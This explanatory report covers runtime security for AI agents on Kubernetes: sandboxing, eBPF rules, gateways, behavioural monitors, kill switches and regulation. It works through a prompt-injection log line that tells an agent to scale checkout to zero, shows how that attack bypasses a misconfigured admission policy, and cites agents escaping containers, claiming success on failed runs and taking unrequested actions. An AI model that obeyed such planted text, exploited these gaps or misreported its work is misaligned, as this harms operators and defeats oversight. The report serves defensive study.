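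Agents make this weakness more serious because they may write and run code that nobody has read. Some can also escape their containers themselves. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately left in containers. The agent software also has flaws. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw between its release in November 2025 and their paper in May 2026.

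gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the node. The Sentry is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself, so hostile code can reach much less of the real kernel. Kata Containers instead runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To take over the node, an attacker would need a flaw in the Sentry, or would have to break out of the virtual machine. AWS Labs, which publishes open-source projects from Amazon's cloud division, describes the choice as a question of which attacks the operator expects. Its table credits ordinary containers only with separating pods from one another, and only when network policies and RBAC are also in place.

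A pod selects its isolation through the `runtimeClassName` field. GoLinuxCloud's *Run Sandboxed Containers with RuntimeClass and gVisor* notes that the field only selects software already present on the node, and that a pod without the field uses runc. Such a pod works normally, so its owner may not notice that it shares the node's kernel. The "restricted" standard doesn't check the field, so an operator needs another admission rule to reject any pod in the sandbox namespace that lacks the field. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox sets the field correctly, but none of the paper's printed policies requires it.

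### Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes developed around programs that run as several interchangeable copies. An agent's working environment is usually a single container that has to keep its files and may sit idle for hours, then need to resume quickly. The Kubernetes project's *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (2026) explains that operators could combine three existing kinds of object for each agent, but managing thousands of such sets would be very hard. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes, replaces them with a single object named Sandbox. Extensions add templates and pools of sandboxes that are already running. The project had reached release 1.0.8 by late October 2026, according to the references in *Sandman* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for training agents.

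Despite its name, a "Sandbox" can be an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel if `runtimeClassName` is not set. The Kata Containers project describes Agent Sandbox as independent of any particular isolation technology, and in the *Agent Sandbox* documentation an operator turns on gVisor by adding that field to the base example.

Podala Narasimha's sandbox adds several restrictions to gVisor:

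- The pod receives no service account token, so the code has no Kubernetes identity to misuse.
- The program can't run as the administrator or gain extra privileges.
- Its system files are read-only, and it can write only to a 512-megabyte scratch folder.
- It can use at most one processor and one gigabyte of memory.
- A fingerprint identifies the exact software image, so nobody can substitute another under the same name.

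Each session gets a new sandbox. If several users shared one, text or files from a hostile session could affect the next.

### The Tetragon rule, line by line

eBPF is a feature of the Linux kernel that lets an administrator load small programs into it, which run whenever a chosen event occurs. Falco, one tool built on it, reports events such as an unexpected command line or network connection. Tetragon can also kill the process responsible. Podala Narasimha uses it to protect service account tokens:

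- `podSelector` limits the rule to pods with the label "agent-sandbox".
- `call: "security_file_open"` attaches the rule to the kernel function that runs a security check when a program opens a file. `syscall: false` specifies that this is an internal function and not a system call.
- `args` selects the function's first input, which identifies the file.
- `matchArgs` compares the file's path with two folders, the places where Kubernetes and Amazon's Kubernetes service put tokens.
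- `matchActions` with `Sigkill` kills the process if the path begins with either one.

The sandbox has no token, so a script that looks for one should find no file. The rule covers the case where someone mounts a token by mistake.

A Tetragon rule meant to detect a script opening a token would probably never trigger if the script runs under gVisor or Kata. Tetragon normally monitors the node's kernel, and gVisor is designed to keep the script's system calls away from that kernel. gVisor's Sentry handles the script's request to open the file, so at most gVisor's own activity reaches the node's kernel. With Kata, the whole operation happens in the virtual machine's kernel.

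The files also contain a smaller mismatch. The rule selects pods by label, but the example puts the label on the Sandbox object, and its pod template has no labels. Unless the Agent Sandbox software copies the label to the pod, the rule selects no pods.

Podala Narasimha counts Tetragon and gVisor as separate defences when working through an attack by malicious generated code. In practice, stronger isolation hides more of the program from tools on the node. An operator who wants both isolation and monitoring must either have gVisor report events itself or run a monitor inside the virtual machine. The Tetragon rule is better suited to ordinary containers, such as those that run the agent and its tools.

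### Seven layers and ten threats

The whole design has seven layers: identity, authorisation (RBAC and admission), isolation, network rules, the gateway, data and secrets, and runtime detection. Governance, which includes approvals and spending limits, spans all of them. Podala Narasimha matches the layers to ten kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example in a cluster | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A planted log line tells the agent to delete a service | Authorisation, gateway, data, governance |
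| Tool misuse | The agent sets a service to zero copies | Authorisation, gateway, governance |
| Confused deputy | The agent uses its own rights for a user who lacks them | Identity, authorisation |
| Tool supply chain | A supplier rewrites a tool's description | Gateway |
| Code execution and escape | A generated script attacks the kernel | Isolation, runtime detection |
| Data theft | The agent sends logs to an outside server | Network, data |
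| Memory poisoning | Planted text persists into later sessions | Data |
| Runaway action | The agent keeps restarting a service whose database is at fault | Gateway, runtime detection, governance |
| Agent impersonation | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | Gateway |
| Untraceable action | Nobody can tell who asked for a change | Identity, gateway, governance |

The gateway is a main control against six of the ten threats and the only main control against two. Podala Narasimha lists supporting controls for those two, but a seven-layer design can still depend heavily on one layer. The table records the author's judgment, so the claim that the layers are independent needs testing.

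### The log-line attack

In the paper's first test case, an attacker controls one program in the prod-payments namespace. The program writes a log line that tells any agent reading it to scale checkout to zero, which would stop the company from taking payments. Four things are supposed to happen:

1. A "reader" agent, which has only read-only tools and no outside connection, reads the logs. It passes a summary, marked as quoted data, to the "planner" agent that chooses actions.
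2. If the planner follows the planted instruction anyway, the gateway's Rego policy refuses to run zero copies of a service.
3. If the gateway has the wrong configuration, the admission policy refuses the change at the API server.
4. The refusals raise an alert.

Podala Narasimha concludes that the attacker has to defeat three independent enforcement points: the separation between the agents, the gateway and the admission policy. The separation is weaker than the other two because the planner still reads text that a hijacked reader agent may have written, whereas CaMeL's interpreter keeps the results of reading outside text away from its planning model. So the guarantee depends on the gateway and the admission policy.

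Suppose the gateway's policy engine is down and the gateway lets calls through. The planner can't send the change to the API server itself, because its pod has no route there. The gateway forwards the call to the Kubernetes tool server, which holds the credentials and runs in a separate namespace under its own service account. That account's role must permit scaling for the tool to work. The admission policy's `matchConditions` line limits the policy to requests from accounts in the "agents" namespace. The tool server's account isn't in that namespace, so the API server skips all three rules and scales checkout to zero replicas.

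Alerts on refusals don't fire either, because nothing refused the call. Of the three enforcement points, only the gateway applied a fixed rule to this request.

The policy applies if someone steals an agent's token and calls the API server with it, which is the case Podala Narasimha says it is for. But the design gives the agents' accounts no access to the Kubernetes API, so the printed policy restricts accounts that already can't change anything. It doesn't cover the accounts that can make changes.

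### How the layers drifted apart

Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere in the paper that the admission bindings should match both agent and tool identities. That is the right goal, but the printed file doesn't do this. A binding puts a policy into force and can limit it to certain namespaces or objects, but it can't select accounts. The accounts belong in the policy's `matchConditions`, where the tool server still needs to be added.

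The line would have been correct in a simpler system where the agent calls the API server with its own account. Moving the credentials to a tool server makes the agent safer, but it also means the admission policy no longer covers the real changes. Nobody would see an error. The gateway would keep refusing requests for zero copies, and the admission policy would look like an unused backup.

Adding the tool server's account still wouldn't cover every case. Podala Narasimha also suggests that requests made on a user's behalf can impersonate that user, so that the user's own permissions apply. The API server then replaces the account's name with the user's before admission control, so a rule that matches service accounts misses the request again. The tool server could add a group that marks the request as coming from an agent, and the policy could check for that group.

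A safer approach is to apply the rules to every account except a short list, such as on-call engineers. This is default deny, so an engineer would complain if the list had a mistake.

Podala Narasimha identifies policy drift as a remaining risk and proposes a test that would expose it, but leaves the test to future work. A tester disables the upper layers one at a time and checks that the next one stops the harmful action. In this case, the tester would turn off the gateway's rule on a test cluster, request zero copies through the tool server and count the copies still running.

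Research offers operators little help with such mistakes. Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments. Every enforcement mechanism in it assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with errors in writing the policy.

### What the three large cloud services provide

Most of the design runs unchanged on the managed Kubernetes services from Amazon (EKS), Microsoft (AKS) and Google (GKE). The main differences are in sandboxing and in network rules based on domain names.

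| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandboxing | Nitro Sandboxes, a virtual machine for each pod | Pod Sandboxing, a Kata virtual machine for each pod | GKE Sandbox, with gVisor or a small virtual machine |
| Managed Agent Sandbox | No, operators install the open-source version | No, operators install the open-source version | Yes |
| Egress rules by domain name | Only on machines that EKS Auto Mode launches | Paid add-on that requires Cilium networking | Yes, with Google's Dataplane V2 networking |
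| Stated limit on those rules | Only this type of machine | Possible slowdown above about 1,000 requests a second per pod | 50 addresses per name |

Podala Narasimha reports that EKS has neither feature built in, and both claims now need correcting. The claim about sandboxing was correct in October 2026, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has since released Nitro Sandboxes. These give each pod a virtual machine with its own kernel at no extra charge, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (2026). One mode protects the node and neighbouring pods from a hostile sandbox, and a "confidential" mode also protects the sandbox from the node's administrators. Pods request the feature through the same `runtimeClassName` field, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

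The statement about domain names was already out of date. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced domain-name rules the previous December, but only for nodes that Auto Mode launches and Amazon manages. On other EKS nodes, an operator still needs Cilium or a forced proxy, as Podala Narasimha advises. According to the AWS user guide, software on each node filters DNS lookups against the list of allowed names. This could prevent the leak possible under Podala Narasimha's Cilium rule, which let an agent look up any name and so send data out through the lookups.

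The figures for AKS and GKE come from Podala Narasimha, who cites Microsoft's and Google's documentation. An operations agent that contacts its model a few times a minute will stay far below 1,000 requests a second, though a shared proxy serving many agents might not. On GKE, if the model host uses more than 50 addresses, the agent may receive one that the rule doesn't cover. Podala Narasimha suggests giving the model host a private address inside the company's network, which all three services support.

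GKE has the most complete sandboxing for agents. Royal and Hockin (2026) announced the general release of the managed version in May 2026 in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*. Podala Narasimha lists gVisor as GKE's isolation method, but GKE now also offers small virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*. Pods not configured to use a sandbox can still run on the same nodes as sandboxed ones. Google intends this option for trusted software such as monitoring tools.

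GKE customers can also put a boundary around Google's AI services that restricts where data can go even when a request has valid credentials. This guards against an attacker who has an account with the same model provider, whom a rule based on names can't detect.

### What isolation costs

Isolation adds little delay for an agent that mostly waits for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running on Kubernetes with gVisor, reports that gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. At most, then, a new connection added about 1% to the response time (5 milliseconds on a 500-millisecond answer).

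File access slowed more, with 20% to 40% overhead on sequential reads in the same deployment. If an agent spends a tenth of its time on such reads, the whole task takes 2% to 4% longer. If it spends half its time on them, as a coding agent working through a large project might, the task takes 10% to 20% longer. Programs that make many small system calls could slow down even more, because gVisor intercepts each one.

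Starting a sandbox can also take time. According to AWS Labs, the first gVisor pod on each node takes about 60 to 90 seconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker to run every job in its own very small virtual machine, and reports that each one starts in a few hundred milliseconds. Operators can avoid most of the wait by keeping a pool of sandboxes running, but they pay for the idle ones.

Virtual machines also limit how many agents fit on a computer. Nitro Sandboxes allow at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, so a machine with 16 virtual processors can run no more than 80. They can't use a graphics processor directly, and on machines whose processor cores run two threads each, customers get half the compute, according to InfoQ. AWS's claim of near-native speed doesn't account for that lost capacity.

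*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) reports no loss of performance from a sandboxing system for hosting models. The test ran a model across two machines with four graphics processors each and measured the effect of separating different users' network traffic. The result is useful for companies that host their own models, but the test didn't measure the performance overhead of running an agent's scripts under gVisor or Kata.

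These figures come from different programs on different machines, so they can't show which kind of isolation adds less overhead. On security, Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs and permission systems against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. An operator choosing between gVisor and a virtual machine should time the agent's own tasks under both.

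## What does monitoring an agent's behaviour add?

Gateways, network rules and admission policies check actions against rules written in advance. Behavioural monitoring can flag an action that those rules permit but that looks unusual for that agent.

### Tying an action to a person

Suppose a clerk at the shop asks the agent to issue a £2,000 refund, which needs a manager's approval. Several components each record part of what happens.

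| Record | Where it comes from | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | The agent's software | What the agent had read before it acted |
| Tool calls | Agent gateway | Which order and what amount |
| Policy decisions | Policy engine and gateway | Which rule held the call, and who approved it |
| System calls | Monitoring tools in the node's kernel | Which files and programs a script used |
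| Network flows | Cilium or an egress proxy | Which hosts the pod contacted |

Engineers join such records into a trace, which gives the whole task one ID. Each operation is a span, which has a start time, an end time and the ID of the span that triggered it. For the refund, the top span covers the clerk's request and records the names of the clerk and the agent. The spans beneath it cover each model call, the order lookup and the refund. The refund span records the gateway's decision, the hash of the approved call and the manager's name. An investigator who starts from the payment can follow the IDs back to the manager and the clerk.

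Podala Narasimha wants one trace to run from the first alert to the API server's audit log. If an alert starts the task, no person requested it, so the trace leads to a service's identity and to whoever approved the action.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for these fields so that different products can read each other's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers model calls, tool calls, the agent's ID and version, and token counts. The standard operations don't include a policy decision or an approval, so a gateway has to add them. The names also change. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and the AI conventions were still in "Development" in May 2026. An alert that searches for an old field name would find nothing and raise no error.

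Records of system calls and network flows normally include no trace ID, so investigators have to match them to a session by pod and time. That is easy if each session has its own sandbox, and much harder if one pod serves twenty customers at once.

Under the conventions, prompts and replies are recorded only if the operator opts in. Leaving them out protects customers' privacy but makes attacks harder to detect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded agent sessions and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. The same design scored 0.917 when given the text of the arguments and responses.

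### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

Podala Narasimha suggests keeping a baseline for each agent's identity and raising an alert when the agent uses a new type of request, enters a new namespace or makes calls at an unusual rate. This suits a human resources clerk who opens 20 to 30 records every day, but an agent's behaviour can be less regular. An agent may summarise complaints in the morning and process refunds in the afternoon, and it may take different steps on two identical requests. Its behaviour can also change suddenly when the operator installs a new model.

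One answer is to keep a separate baseline for each goal. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework from the bank Barclays, compare how often an agent does each kind of thing now (*Q*) with how often it did so before under the same goal (*P*). They measure the gap by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

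The divergence is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the shop's agent normally divides its calls into 50% lookups, 45% emails and 5% refunds, and this week the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is about 0.05. The extra refunds might be due to fraud or to ordinary returns after Christmas. The measure wouldn't detect the theft of a single customer's record by email, because that email looks the same as an ordinary reply.

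A new agent has no history, so MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals if there are any. Otherwise, it starts with cautious thresholds and adjusts them as data arrives.

A detector can also learn patterns from its baseline that don't carry over to new tasks. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that training and test sessions shared tasks, the detector that used no text scored 0.898. On tasks that were not in its training data, it scored 0.64. It had mostly learned which tools go with which task, so an operator who tested it only on familiar tasks would have greatly overestimated it.

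Baselines work better where the work follows a fixed procedure. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) profiles a clinic's triage agent from its gateway logs. The agent looks up the patient's symptoms, chooses departments, then fetches their checklists. It may handle orthopaedics before psychiatry or the reverse, so the system breaks each run into short sequences whose order doesn't vary. It flags a run that contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one that doesn't fit the facts, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

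### Agent-Sentry's three checks

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns a baseline from earlier runs and uses it to block tool calls before they take effect. For each argument in a call, it records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the contacts list, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email.

1. A classifier examines the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments, and decides to allow the call, block it or treat it as ambiguous. One version is a trained model, and another combines eleven hand-written tests.
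2. An ambiguous call goes to a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. The system allows the call if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares any call that is still undecided with the user's request.

The paper gives an example that a list of permitted recipients can't handle. In some tasks, the user wants to email a colleague. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text instructs the agent to email the same colleague. A fixed list must either include the colleague's address and allow the attack, or omit it and break the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry passes the suspicious call to the language model, which blocks it because the user didn't ask for an email.

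In their abstract, Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They fitted and tested the rules behind those figures on the same recorded runs. They also report stricter tests, and the last column below shows what each result would mean for a team that runs 1,000 harmless tasks a day.

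| Version and test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed | Harmless tasks stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, tested on the runs they were fitted to | 94.3% | 95.1% | 49 |
| Rules, tested on runs held back from fitting | 93.2% | 87.1% | 129 |
| Rules, fitted only to a different benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% | 209 |
| Trained model, fitted only to a different benchmark | 90.9% | 64.4% | 356 |

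If a person needs five minutes to examine and restart each stopped task, 49 stopped tasks a day would take about four hours and 129 would take nearly eleven. With one real attack a day, almost every stop would still be a false alarm, as with prompt firewalls.

Unfamiliar work raises the number of false stops much more than the number of missed attacks. This is partly because the benchmark tasks often tell the agent to find a bill in a file and pay it, so the account number comes from an untrusted source even when nothing is wrong. Sequeira and colleagues wrote a larger benchmark in which users typically supply some of these details themselves. On that benchmark, the trained model allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, blocked 96.8% of attacks, and needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. Each call to the language model takes about 1.2 seconds, so the average delay per task was under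 a tenth of a second. A company whose staff include such details in their requests could expect results closer to these.

The samples are small, with 126 harmless runs across seven agents in the two older benchmarks. The rules stopped three of the shopping agent's 11 harmless runs when tested on runs that weren't used to fit them. Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so they didn't measure what a live agent does after a refusal. They blocked 91% to 92% of attacks with each of three standard wordings, but didn't test attacks revised to get past the system. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to label where each value came from. It checks those labels against the source text, which makes a false label less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

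The comparison with Progent is less informative than it looks, because Sequeira and colleagues gave Progent one fixed policy per agent and didn't use its option of having a language model write rules for each task. With that setup, Progent allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs on the new benchmark.

### What other detectors have caught

Several other published detectors look for failures rather than attacks. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seldom report their own failures. In one benchmark, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs.

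| Detector | Caught | Harmless or successful runs flagged | When it raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% of abnormal runs | about 3% | After the run |
| Zavrak, best detector, RAS-Eval sessions | 92.7% of attacks | 7.1% | After the session |
| Zavrak, same method, ATBench sessions | 64.3% of attacks | 27.4% | After the session |
| *CURA* | 42.3% of failures | 6.6% | Typically 31 steps before the end |

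The 3% for TraceAegis is derived from its published precision and recall, assuming half the test runs were normal, as its accuracy figure implies. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the usual order of steps. The agent in that exercise followed a fixed five-stage procedure, and the paper doesn't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

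MI9 has the highest figure of all, with 99.81% of violations detected in 1,033 scenarios. But no agent ran in that test. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results. Wang and colleagues also define the false-positive rate as false alarms divided by all detections, which doesn't give the share of harmless runs that MI9 would interrupt. The framework blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations as they happened, which is a more useful number, and detected most of the rest without preventing them.

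Precision alone can mislead too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that flags agents stuck in loops. On one set of coding tasks, 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but about 84% of all runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have been almost as accurate. On another set, it caught every failure, but only 16% of its alarms were correct, no better than flagging every run. The setting with no false alarms caught 11.3% of failures.

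Evidence from live systems is scarcer. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for plausible but wrong output from a production agent. The monitor ran for 12 days and raised no alarms, so the paper gives no precision figure. The paper also reports that people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier incidents.

### Slowing, restricting and stopping an agent

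Stopping an agent at the first alarm can do damage of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that somebody halts partway through, leaving the firm with positions it hasn't hedged. MI9 has four milder responses, in order of severity:

- The agent keeps working, while the system records more and a person confirms risky decisions.
- The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goal until someone reviews it.
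- The agent loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
- The agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake answers, so reviewers can observe it safely.

If the agent has delegated work, the restrictions may have to cover the other agents as well.

A usage limit can be enforced without judging what behaviour is normal. Podala Narasimha gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, changes to the cluster, model tokens and money. A circuit breaker is a rule that suspends an agent after repeated signs of trouble, such as several failed repairs of the same program, a run of refused calls, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting the checkout service when the fault is in a database. Each restart is permitted but makes the outage worse. The circuit breaker stops the agent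 after a set number of attempts and passes the incident to an engineer. Podala Narasimha considers loops like this the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker.

For an agent that has to stop completely, the design calls for a single rehearsed action with four parts:

1. Revoke the agent's service account and its cloud identity, or replace their credentials.
2. Scale the agent to zero, so that Kubernetes shuts down its pods.
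3. Apply a network policy that quarantines any pod still running.
4. End the agent's sessions at the gateway.

Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity and ending the gateway sessions is enough, because the agent can act only through the gateway. But the paper's Cilium rule leaves the pod a direct route to the model host and unrestricted DNS lookups, so the quarantine is essential. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies are additive, so a new policy that permits nothing leaves the older permissions in force. The operator has to remove the old rule or use one that explicitly denies traffic, which Cilium supports.

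A rehearsal should also cover what happens afterwards. If software such as Argo CD keeps the cluster in line with a stored configuration, it may restart the agent. Scaling to zero deletes the pod and any evidence inside it, so the team should copy what it needs once the quarantine is in place and before scaling down. The team also needs to stop any scripts the agent started in separate sandboxes.

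### When the alarm comes too late

After an alarm, a company can undo or repair the effects of some actions, such as by restarting a service, restoring a deleted record from a backup or replacing a stolen password. Once an email has disclosed a customer's address to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure, but the alarm still helps it limit further losses and warn the people affected.

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) measures such delays by the number of actions an agent takes under the old rule. This is λ*t* if the agent takes λ actions an hour and the new rule takes *t* hours to reach it. In Sharma's example, 5,000 medical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour for 14 days, which comes to 168 million. This is an upper limit on the number that break the new rule, since most of them would comply with it anyway. The same calculation applies to alarms. If the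 shop's agent sends 30 emails an hour, five more go out if someone responds after ten minutes, and 420 if no one responds for 14 hours, until morning.

Even a rule can detect a violation too late to prevent it. One of MI9's examples requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent making it. Unless something else holds the transfer, the rule detects a missing approval a minute after the money has moved.

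Chris Webber of Teleport, which sells access controls, argues in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* that security teams should enforce rules at every step instead of relying on finding anomalies afterwards. Webber reasons that anomaly detection assumed each account belonged to a known person or service, while an agent may act with its user's credentials and start 25 copies of itself.

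But enforcement needs a rule, and for many bad actions nobody has written one. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access-control paper in the survey that addressed the problem. Podala Narasimha accepts that a permitted restart may still be the wrong decision. Sharma's design has the same gap, because its audit log records a harmful action that fits the rules as compliant. Monitoring is often the only control that could catch such an action.

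Reviewing an agent's sessions after they end can be useful. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. That is at most one session in 10,000, few enough for people to investigate. The monitor also caught everything that employees had separately reported, but the number of incidents that both missed is unknown.

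Webber is right about actions that can't be reversed. For those, a monitor protects the company only if it can hold the call while checking it, as Agent-Sentry does, and the company has to accept that some legitimate calls will be stopped. It can reduce that number by holding only the few calls that matter, such as emails to outside addresses and payments, and reviewing everything else later. A review can also produce a new rule, which the gateway can then enforce without a baseline.

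## Do standards and laws require enforcement at runtime?

Standards and laws mostly don't require enforcement at runtime. As of December 2026, none of the main texts that bear on agents sets a general requirement for a check outside the model that can block an agent's action. Two binding laws partly require one. The EU AI Act does so for systems it classes as high-risk, and the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does so for electronic health data. The other texts are advisory, including NIST's posts on agent identity, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), and a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software flaws.

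| Text | Force | Working control | Record | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Means for people to intervene and stop the system, "appropriate" cybersecurity | Automatic event logs | Technical documentation, instructions for use |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Technical limits on who and what can open health data | Records of activity | Risk analysis, written policies |
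| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Least privilege, network allowlists, means to halt an agent | Evidence from incidents | Response plans |
| NIST's posts on agent identity | Voluntary | Narrow access that expires | A trail the agent can't alter | None |
| OWASP's list | Voluntary | Suggestions for each risk | Suggestions | None |

### What NIST and OWASP ask for

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work for NIST and imposes no requirements on companies that run agents.

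NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began a second effort the same month with a concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to log agents' actions and limit prompt injection. The centre received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In the same article, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that standards are normally much more mature before the centre starts this kind of work.

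Companies also responded to a separate NIST request about securing agents. Summarizing the responses, the Technology Policy Institute (2026) reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, but their position is consistent with the evidence from adaptive attacks.

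NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, describes new security problems that "model-only" guardrails are "not yet fully equipped to solve". In FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage, paraphrased this as saying that such guardrails are not sufficient. NIST's wording is more cautious, since "not yet" leaves room for better models to solve these problems. NIST took the firmer position in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), from which Biometric Update quotes the phrase "guardrails alone are insufficient".

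Neither sentence creates a duty. Most of the August post is about giving each agent its own identity, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. It comes closest to runtime enforcement when it recommends AuthZEN, a standard way for software to send requests to an external policy decision point.

In September, according to Greatwood, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development. Michael Ogata of NIST told GovCIO's *NIST Explores AI's Role in DevSecOps* that the work also covers tracing an agent's actions to an accountable person. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as "potential" and invites comments. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, and companies will not be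 required to follow the guide. NIST also concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten of its October tenets.

The incident practices that NIST published in October with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, are the most specific. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they call for least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. These are fully enforced controls, but the practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

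The playbook's central term, "SI control incident", means a significant *uninstructed* action that gets around the operator's policies or controls. An action counts as instructed if an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes the attack that worries most companies. If a stranger's email made the shop's agent send out customer records, that would be an ordinary security incident. OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that renews a contract unasked could qualify if the action were significant enough. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed.

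Voluntary guidance can lead to requirements. An executive order made federal agencies plan for NIST's zero-trust model, and the law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's agent standards to eventually influence procurement requirements and supervision.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, begins with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. The other entries cover the supply chain, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP suggests countermeasures for each and adds a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs.

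Practitioners compiled the list to set priorities, and it has no pass mark. A vendor can match a product to the ten headings and advertise full coverage without running a test. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design similarly matched its layers to ten threats, but its admission policy did not apply to the account that makes the changes.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's requirements for logging, oversight and cybersecurity apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. The recruiter's CV-scoring model in David C's example would almost certainly count as high-risk, but the shop's support agent probably wouldn't.

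**Logging.** Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. For a recruitment agent, the provider must decide which events matter, and might log the scores but not the tool calls.

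**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". These controls must work at runtime, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. An agent that rejects 400 applicants in a minute may finish before anyone can stop it.

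The Act has one rule that resembles a gate. For remote biometric identification, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Software could enforce this by holding the result until then, as an agent gateway holds a refund for approval. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

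Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient "against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", which describes prompt injection well. But the cybersecurity measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider could argue that a prompt firewall is appropriate, and the Act doesn't specify how often attacks would have to succeed for the firewall to be inadequate.

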